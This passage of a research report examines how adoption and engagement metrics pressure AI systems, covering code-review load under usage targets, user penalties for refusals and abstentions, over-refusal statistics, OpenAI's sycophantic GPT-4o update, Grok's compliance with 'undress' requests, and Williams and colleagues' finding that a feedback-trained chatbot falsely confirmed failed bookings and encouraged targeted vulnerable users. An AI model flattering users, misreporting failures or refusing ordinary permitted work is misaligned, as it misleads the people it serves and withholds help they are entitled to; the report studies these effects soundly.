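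Amazon's claim of a correlation is plausible, but the correlation may be too weak for judging individuals. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, the number of commits (saved changes to the code) was only about 10% higher. If that relationship held over a wider range, ten times the tokens would go with about 37% more commits. Token use also varied widely between engineers. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times as high as at the 10th.

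A high count does not prove waste, either. JetBrains also surveyed its staff about the coding agents they used. In 89% of the assessments by technical employees, the respondent had given the agent tasks besides coding that week, such as analysis or planning, which commits do not capture.

### Whether usage pressure weakens checking

Padding wastes time and money, but a pointless query does little damage if nobody acts on the answer. Deployments become less cautious if people under pressure also check less of the AI's output, or use it for work where they would otherwise have held back. Several writers believe this happens. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research programme on software delivery, Conaway (2026) thinks developers rewarded for volume probably become more willing to accept poor AI-generated code without rigorous review, but offers no data on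 this. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI-assisted work, links adoption under management pressure to unchecked, low-quality output. Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz that careless use of AI-generated code seemed to be behind some outages. These are informed opinions and anecdotes from people who have good reason to notice the problem but cannot measure it.

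The best measurements come from He and colleagues, who studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The metric was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

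The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

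People were doing more checking than before, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 drew a written comment from a person and 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100. About 65 of them drew a written comment, and about 99 had no human review. The number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold because reviewers could not keep pace with the increase in output. The count of merged pull requests captured that increase but not the growth in unreviewed code.

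It is unclear whether the code got worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of all changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that both measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the lost human review may have been a formality, or the automated reviewers may have been good enough to replace it. If so, some of the caution the company gave up was unnecessary.

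The study also cannot show that the target caused the decline in human review. It had no similar company without a target for comparison, and output changed little when the officer announced the goal. Output rose as individual developers started using AI and then used it more, so a company that adopted the same tools without a target might have run short of reviewers too. The target was for merged code, not AI use. An engineer can meet a quota for AI queries with questions that have no effect on the product, but can raise the number of merged pull requests only by getting more changes accepted.

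Some evidence suggests that individual reviewers are more suspicious of AI's work than of people's. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review and got about 9% more comments. In a survey of developers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 52.6% would rely on a human author's reasoning when reviewing complicated logic, while 15.0% would trust AI output because it passed its tests. The two options are not exactly equivalent, and respondents may overstate how careful they are. They also used about the same number of checks for human and AI code.

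The main difficulty therefore seems to be the volume of AI-written code rather than reviewers' attitudes, and using AI to review the code may not solve it. A larger survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code.

The claim that usage quotas reduce checking is therefore an inference. It assumes that quotas increase output and that more output overstretches reviewers, and only the second assumption has good evidence. The inference is reasonable for coding agents, whose output goes into products, but much weaker for the medical-device company, where a large part of the volume was padding that probably nobody used. That company's branches lowered the quota at different times, so a researcher with the right records could have tested the claim directly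 by comparing the error rate in customer documents or regulatory filings under the two quotas.

### The case for a quota

Employers who set quotas are responding to a real difficulty in getting employees to try new tools. After a month, about one in seven employees at the medical-device company had started using a tool that could save a salesperson half an hour on one task. Roytburg quotes an analyst, Gil Luria, who disliked Amazon's leaderboard but argued that most people will not try a new way of working without some incentive. Even Conaway, who thinks leaderboards do more harm than good, accepts that they can get hesitant developers to experiment and can reveal skilled users who might teach their colleagues.

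Some evidence suggests that the benefits depend on heavy use. At the company that doubled its output, starting to use AI raised a developer's pull requests by about 12%, and the gain grew with continued use. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as many pull requests as before, from their first month onwards, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers may simply use AI more, and He and colleagues treat the comparison between heavy and light users as descriptive. If heavy use did cause the gains, an employer would have good reason to push light users to use the tools more.

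Reluctance to use AI can come from experience as well as inertia. Conaway cites a DORA survey in which about 30% of developers trusted AI output only a little or not at all. Some of them have probably never given the tools a fair trial, and a quota might change their minds. Others may have tried the tools on difficult code and found mistakes. A quota would put the same pressure on both groups.

The level of the quota also matters. When the medical-device company cut its quota from 200 to 100, even employees who had tried the assistant before they had to sent about 53 fewer queries a month, including 38 fewer that were repeated or off-task. The old quota had been more than they could use well. The lower one did not seem to deter newcomers, since first-time use rose briefly when branches switched to it. Gong and colleagues could not test whether a much smaller quota, or one that expired after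 the first few months, would have brought in as many people.

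## Whether refusals and admissions of ignorance are penalised

Users clearly dislike it when an assistant declines to answer, whether because the answer could cause harm (a refusal) or because the assistant does not know (an abstention). Most can leave, give it a low rating or choose a rival, though an employee with a query quota has to keep using it. Whether caution lowers adoption metrics depends partly on how many users respond in these ways, and the evidence that they use the system less is mixed. Developers also compare models on tests, many of which give no credit for declining, so a cautious model can score below its rivals before it has any users.

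### False answers and abstentions

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared abstentions with the false answers they are meant to prevent. Each of the 599 US participants saw responses to 18 general questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it. One version of the system gave nine correct answers and nine false ones. The other versions declined to answer two or four of the questions and split the rest evenly between correct and false. Some of these versions gave a reason for declining, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Nahar and colleagues call these responses refusals, but the stated reasons fit abstentions.

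| Version of the system | Satisfaction with correct answers (1 to 5) | With false answers | With abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, at about 3.1 versus 3.9 out of 5 on average, but were still much more satisfied with a false answer than with an abstention. Their stated opinions were milder than these ratings. When Nahar and colleagues asked whether they would rather get some answer than none, the average response was close to the middle of the scale.

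Explaining abstentions raised participants' satisfaction with them by 0.68 points when they were rare. When the system abstained four times, the gain was only 0.18 points, which could easily be chance. Without an explanation, participants disliked abstentions equally at both frequencies.

Under these ratings, even a system that abstained only when it was about to be wrong would score lower. If the first version in the table replaced four of its nine false answers with explained abstentions, it would make 44% fewer errors, but its average satisfaction would fall from 3.38 to about 3.03.

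Nahar and colleagues found no sign that a cautious system gains trust by admitting ignorance, because abstaining did not make its other answers seem more accurate. But half of the other answers in this experiment were false in every version, so participants were right to draw no conclusion from the abstentions. A real system that abstains on the questions it is least likely to get right would be more reliable on the rest, and regular users might notice over several months.

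The questions also had well-established answers, and participants lost nothing by accepting a false one. Someone checking a drug dose might value an abstention more.

### Refusals because of possible harm

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful experiment on refusals, reported in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 people eight requests each, along with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. One request was for an explanation of how vaccines work, made by either a medical student or someone writing a speech against vaccination. The chatbot either answered in full or held back in one of four ways.

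A full answer scored about 5.5 out of 7 for both satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. A bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and willingness by 2.98. When the chatbot explained its refusal, the drops were 2.68 and 2.19, and they were about the same when it offered related information instead. Partial compliance, in which the chatbot gave general information on the subject but left out anything specific enough to act on, caused the smallest drops, at 1.41 and 1.21 points.

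Partial compliance may have an advantage partly because it hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that seems cooperative but doesn't disclose that anything is being withheld. A user who doesn't notice a refusal has no reason to resent it or to look for the missing information elsewhere. An HR assistant that partially complied with a question about dismissal might score well but leave the employee worse informed than if it had openly handed the question off.

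The imagined motive had almost no effect on how participants rated the responses overall. They were satisfied with full answers even when the motive was malicious, and in a fuller analysis, refusals reduced satisfaction more when the motive was malicious than when it was harmless. The penalty therefore applies to justified refusals as well as mistaken ones. However, participants were only role-playing, and many of the requests sounded so innocent that any refusal would have been surprising.

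Votes by people asking their own questions support the same conclusion. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two models and choose the better response or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used a classifier with 88% accuracy to sort the responses in 49,938 of these comparisons.

| Type of response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
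| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a caveat about the model's limits | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Declined for lack of knowledge or ability | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Declined on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, and responses that declined for lack of knowledge or ability won 13%. Voters seemed to object to getting no answer rather than to caution, since answers with an ethical caveat did as well as ordinary ones.

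The effect on a model's overall standing depends on how often it refuses. Ethical refusals were 2.7% of all responses. If they had won as often as ordinary answers, the average win rate would have been less than one percentage point higher. For a model that refuses 10% of requests, the same calculation gives a loss of 2.8 points, which could matter in a close ranking. These comparisons don't adjust for differences between the requests that lead to refusals and other requests. Pasch also found that voters were more tolerant when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

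Current models often refuse in the ways that users like least. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models partially complied in only 4% of responses, and most usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds. A developer could probably recover some goodwill by rewording refusals, without answering any additional harmful requests.

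### Tests that reward guessing

Test scoring can penalise refusals and admissions of ignorance, just as impatient users can. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score even when p is 1%.

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests should announce a penalty for wrong answers. The test sets a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then earns, on average,

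p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both have a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. The first model answers everything and, on average, gets 69 right and 31 wrong. The second abstains on the 40 hard questions and, on average, gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Which model ranks higher depends on how the test scores wrong answers.

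| Points for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| +0.7 (implied by users' satisfaction) | 90.7 | 59.1 |
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 69 | 57 |
| −0.25 (threshold of 20%) | 61.25 | 56.25 |
| −1 (threshold of 50%) | 38 | 54 |
| −3 (threshold of 75%) | −24 | 48 |

The first row converts Nahar and colleagues' ratings into the same units. If an unexplained abstention is worth 0 and a correct answer is worth 1, a false answer is worth about 0.7. If abstentions are instead rare and explained, a false answer is worth about 0.6. By this rough conversion, user satisfaction favours guessing even more strongly than a right-or-wrong test does. Many developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this may teach a model to guess when it is unsure.

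With a threshold of 20%, the model that guesses rightly scores higher, because errors do little harm and a 30% chance of a correct answer is worth the risk. The right penalty is the cost of a wrong answer divided by the value of a correct one. For an HR assistant whose correct answers are worth $7.20 each, that is about 2.8 points if an error costs $20 and about 69 points if it costs $500. A single public test can't suit both settings, but a buyer could rescore the results for either one if they included separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions.

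Scoring rules for refusals vary more. Nous Research, the developer of the Hermes models, built RefusalBench, a test in which fewer refusals mean a higher score in most categories. This fits the company's aims, since *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the models as "neutrally-aligned". But anyone who used the score as a general measure of quality would treat most refusals as faults, including those another developer intended.

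A test can also penalise refusals unintentionally. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, counts a run as a failure if the agent refuses to continue. It also reports the refusal rate separately, so readers can distinguish an agent that refuses to attack a system from one that lacks the skill.

Other tests ignore refusals, a gap that *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out in bias tests that examine only the content of answers. In one of its two sets of responses, all 63 confirmed refusals came from a single model, Llama 3.1. A test that drops such responses gives cautious models an advantage, because a model can avoid a bad score by declining to discuss certain nationalities.

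Some scoring systems favour refusals. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes instructions for an AI judge to treat a clear, brief refusal as the correct response to a dangerous request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, several of the reward models, which score responses during training, ranked a bare refusal first when the motive was malicious. They often ranked partial compliance last, although users preferred it to any other response short of full compliance. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than people do. A developer that relies on such judges might end up with a model that refuses more than its users would like, so automated scoring does not always create pressure against caution.

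### How much of the penalty is deserved

Over-refusal is a defect, and metrics should penalise it. Nahar and colleagues cite an extreme case from HalluLens, a benchmark for false statements by AI. On one factual task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, so a buyer who looked only at errors would have chosen it, even though it wrongly declined 56.77% of the questions that had an answer.

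That model is old, but newer ones also decline without good reason. *Blind Refusal* (2026) is named for models' tendency to refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. It measured how often responses considered whether there was a good reason to set the rule aside, which a model must do to distinguish worthwhile refusals from pointless ones. The figure was 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

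Removing refusals can also be harmless. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested models on political requests, including some that asked for only one side of an issue, and treated a lower refusal rate as better. Its training method cut refusals from 4% to zero and raised the score for even-handedness from 82% to 98%, so the model did not need to refuse requests to be even-handed. On the same test, GPT-5.5 refused 1% of requests and Grok 4.3 refused 10%.

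Other results are more favourable to cautious models. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test based on professional codes of ethics, pairs each request that conflicts with a code with a harmless counterpart. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 conflicting requests and only 7 of the harmless ones. No model refused more than 8 harmless requests, or 2.9%. Models that were better at avoiding conflicts tended to refuse slightly more of the harmless requests.

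Even a model that is good at recognising harm could draw largely justified complaints about its refusals, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one request in 100 conflicts with a code. Out of 10,000 requests, a model with Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rates would decline 67 of the 100 conflicting ones and about 248 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly four-fifths of its refusals would be over-refusals. The real share should be lower, because most everyday requests look nothing like a conflicting one.

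The same point complicates the user studies. Every question in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had a known answer, so participants had some reason to regard an abstention as a failure. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, half of the motives were harmless, and refusing in those cases was a mistake. The penalty is most clearly undeserved where people preferred a false answer to an abstention, or resented a refusal despite having a malicious motive.

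Counting refusals is error-prone. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts that is unrelated to the Nous Research test of the same name, used three AI judges in one check. One judge labelled 58.1% of the responses as non-responsive, while the other two gave that label to 17.3% and 10.5%. The affected responses contained long technical answers. A company that relied on the first judge might have loosened its safeguards in response to a measurement error.

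### From a disliked response to a lost contract

Dissatisfaction lowers an adoption metric only if users act on it. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) looked for evidence that they do in records of real conversations with 15 models. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, concentrating on requests that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky.

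In seven of the 13 samples large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal clearly reduced the chance of another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was 9.8 points.

A simple comparison of refused and answered requests would have exaggerated how much refusals drive users away. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev compared similar requests. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the response. A product team that saw only the raw gap could blame its safeguards for departures that would have happened anyway.

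Refusals can also increase measured use. In one sample of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. A count of queries would record these repeated attempts as engagement, just as Microsoft's dashboard counted more time saved whenever a user reworded a request.

The total effect may be small in ordinary traffic. In Kireyev's general sample, a refusal by GPT-4o raised the chance that a conversation would end early by 7.6 percentage points. If the model refused 3% of opening requests, about two in every 1,000 conversations would end early as a result. If it refused 20%, about 15 would. Kireyev warns against applying these estimates to consumer products, because the people in the data were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers.

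Ending a conversation is also different from giving up on a product, so whether users return would be better evidence than whether they send a third message. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress. That suggests some users have little patience, but the failures may not have caused the departures, and many such failures are not refusals.

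The two experiments suggest different effects on whether users would return. Zheng and colleagues found that participants were less willing to use a chatbot again, by nearly three points, but they asked immediately after a single refusal. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the system overall after all 18 responses, including whether they intended to use it in future. The system that never abstained scored only 0.09 points higher out of 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. Only participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty clearly preferred it, by 0.41 points. Nahar and colleagues' approach is closer to the experience of an employee who uses an assistant every day and gets useful answers most of the time.

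A model can also refuse more than its rivals and still be more popular. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect which model users choose. Proprietary models refused more often than open ones but kept larger market shares because their answers were better. The proprietary models' strictness mainly helped weaker open models compete for risky requests, so a supplier might lose those requests but keep the customer.

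None of these studies measured contract renewals, and the person who renews a contract is often not the person who was refused. A manager may never see satisfaction ratings, or may value refusals because a harmful answer would bring legal trouble. In the HR department with two assistants, staff might well prefer the one that interprets employment contracts, while the manager prefers the one that doesn't. A supplier could test whether refusals affect renewals by tightening the refusal rules for a random half of its customers and comparing renewals a year later.

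## Engagement metrics in decisions to release chatbots

The developer of a consumer chatbot can learn within days how users react to a new version by trying it on some of them and counting how many come back, whereas a manager who renews a workplace assistant may never learn how staff felt about its refusals. Adoption metrics that track how often people return or how long they stay are usually called engagement metrics. If a developer uses them to choose which version everyone gets, a version that is slightly less pleasant because it is more careful may never reach the public. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have both made decisions that fit this description, though it is clear in only one case that users' approval determined the outcome.

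### From an A/B test to a release rule

Suppose a developer gives a new version of its chatbot to 100,000 randomly chosen users, while another 100,000 keep the old one. The next day, 50,600 people return in the first group and 50,000 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 440, so the developer can conclude that the new version brings more people back. The test doesn't show why, since either better answers or more flattery could account for the extra 600 people.

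An A/B test determines which chatbot is released if the developer commits to launching the winner, but in practice developers check other things first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process in spring 2025. Each candidate model went through automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on trials by staff, and safety evaluations. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then gave promising candidates to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

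In a process like this, a fault that no blocking test covers counts against a candidate only if users or staff object to it. If users like the fault, candidates that have it do better in the A/B test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them to please them. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

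OpenAI traced the fault to training. At one stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring responses. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

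OpenAI said it had no release test for sycophancy. The other behaviour tests looked good and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account says that users liked the update, but not that they used ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported the increased use in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

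HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". The team found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the channel was not formally part of the testing, but the employees describe a clearer warning than the company has acknowledged.

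OpenAI does not deny that it tracks return visits. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, a decision that was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage mattered. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

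That is a fair reading of most return visits, but a poor one for HH, because users' ratings helped train the update and then, along with return visits, helped judge it. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, so the A/B result was weak evidence that HH was more useful. OpenAI had apparently relied on such signals before this update. ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' preferences showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the preferences because people liked the model, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make it unsafe.

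The episode combined a design response with selection. Adding the ratings to training changed the product to please users, although nobody meant to weaken a safeguard, and choosing HH from a handful of candidates was a clear case of selection. HH lost a mild form of caution, in that it was less willing to tell people they were wrong. Neither account reports that it refused fewer dangerous requests.

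### New release checks and a "Code Orange"

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, as safety failures already could. OpenAI committed to acting on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on trials, and let volunteers try some models before launch.

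Under the new rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped the launch of HH. But the rule doesn't specify how strong a doubt has to be, so much still depends on who decides and how badly the company wants to launch.

The next default model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more cautious than GPT-4o. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental-health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

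Some users found the new, safer model cold. In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. He said users could choose its personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

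The message links a safety improvement to disappointing use. It does not show that OpenAI removed a safeguard to meet the goal, and the company said an October update had made the model better at recognising distress. A chatbot can also be warm and still disagree with people.

Later changes to ChatGPT provide mixed evidence about the influence of engagement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that an update in early March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and similar interruptions in response to user feedback. This change was harmless if the caveats really were unnecessary. About two weeks later, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", which had presumably encouraged people to send another message, so engagement was probably not the company's only concern.

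### The end of automatic routing for free users

GPT-5 came with a router, a program that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it responds, which can take minutes. The router was mainly a way to get better answers to hard problems, but it also improved safety by sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them.

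On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for people on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning themselves. The claim that engagement motivated the change rests on a single unnamed source in a WIRED report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, who said the router had hurt daily active users because reasoning models took so long. The timing fits this claim, since Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT about a week earlier and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve it, according to reports relayed by Fortune (2025).

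Cost would explain the decision just as well. Altman had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Reasoning models are expensive to run, and free users pay nothing. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which makes sense if cost was the main concern, but is also consistent with a concern about daily users if subscribers are more willing to wait.

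OpenAI gave WIRED a third explanation, that feedback from free and Go users showed they preferred the standard chat. It said it might bring the router back once the technology improved. In the release notes, it described the change as a way "to maximize choice", but few people are likely to use that choice. If free users went back to their old habits, their use of reasoning would fall by at least six-sevenths.

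OpenAI defended the loss of distress routing by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. If the fast model had become good enough at conversations with distressed users, the safeguard was no longer needed. Comparing real conversations of this kind with and without the routing would be more convincing than a benchmark score.

The evidence is better for a smaller, later change. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning model because "users prefer faster responses", and it made another small cut in February after further tests. The conflict between speed and thoroughness may be easing, though. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it continues to think, so users can begin reading before it finishes.

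### xAI and "user active seconds"

xAI's choices were more deliberate, according to a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. After leaving a government post in May 2025, Musk pressed staff to make the company's chatbot, Grok, more popular. Two people said that in meeting after meeting Musk championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend conversing with the chatbot.

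The metric's influence is clearest in Grok's AI companions, characters designed for ongoing personal conversation. In source code that the Post obtained from Grok's website and verified, the instructions for a companion called Ani described it as "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive of the user. Another companion's instructions were to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. These instructions are hard to explain except as a way to keep people talking.

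xAI also relaxed its limits on sexual content. It had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but that rule had changed by summer 2025. For most of that year, its AI safety team had two or three people. At X, the social network that Musk also owns, safety staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" people, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. By June, users were publicly pointing out that it did this to photographs of real women. In December, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, which let such images spread much faster and more widely. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated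 that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children.

Siddiqui and colleagues present all of this as part of the push for popularity. For the images, the evidence for that connection is timing and employees' impressions. The article doesn't describe a test in which looser limits increased user active seconds, and editing a photograph doesn't necessarily take much conversation. Musk had marketed Grok as edgy since its launch, so he might have relaxed the limits regardless of any metric.

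Neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions. Publicly, Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images generated by Grok", said the chatbot refuses to produce anything illegal, and described failures as bugs that the company fixes immediately. X said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal. Image generation in Grok became available only to paying accounts, and xAI advertised new safety jobs.

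Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Some new users may have tried it out of curiosity and then left, but a manager who looked only at downloads would have judged the month very successful.

### Engagement ranking on Twitter

In company episodes, a metric's influence can't be separated from other factors. Research on social media comes closer to isolating it, because researchers can compare what an engagement-based algorithm shows people with what they would otherwise have seen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the site's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent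 tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). These effects are small to moderate, but the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that algorithmic ranking kept people on the site longer.

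Surveying users may be a good defence against outrage but a poor one against flattery. On Twitter, asking people what they wanted would have exposed a problem that engagement metrics did not show. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what participants said they valued, anger and hostility fell, although the selection may have leaned more towards views that participants already held. Asking users would not have exposed the problem with HH, because its test users preferred its responses as well as coming back more often.

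### Training a chatbot on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when ratings drive training, as they partly did for HH. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another model gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the results. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

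In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rated it well if it encouraged them. It began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

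The researchers also ran a more realistic version in which only 2% of therapy users rewarded bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Harm this concentrated is easy to miss, because even if every conversation with the 2% went badly, a tester who read 20 conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of the bad ones.

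Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference to the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the harm in the first place, and in the 2% version they showed no change. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the chatbot to replace false confirmations with subtle discouragement, which is harder to detect.

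Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how common such ratings are. The booking result requires the weakest assumptions, because any customer might give a good rating to a confirmation they can't check. Admitting a booking error is the same kind of caution as admitting ignorance, and users in other experiments were much less satisfied when a chatbot admitted ignorance than when it gave a false answer.

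### Competing for an audience

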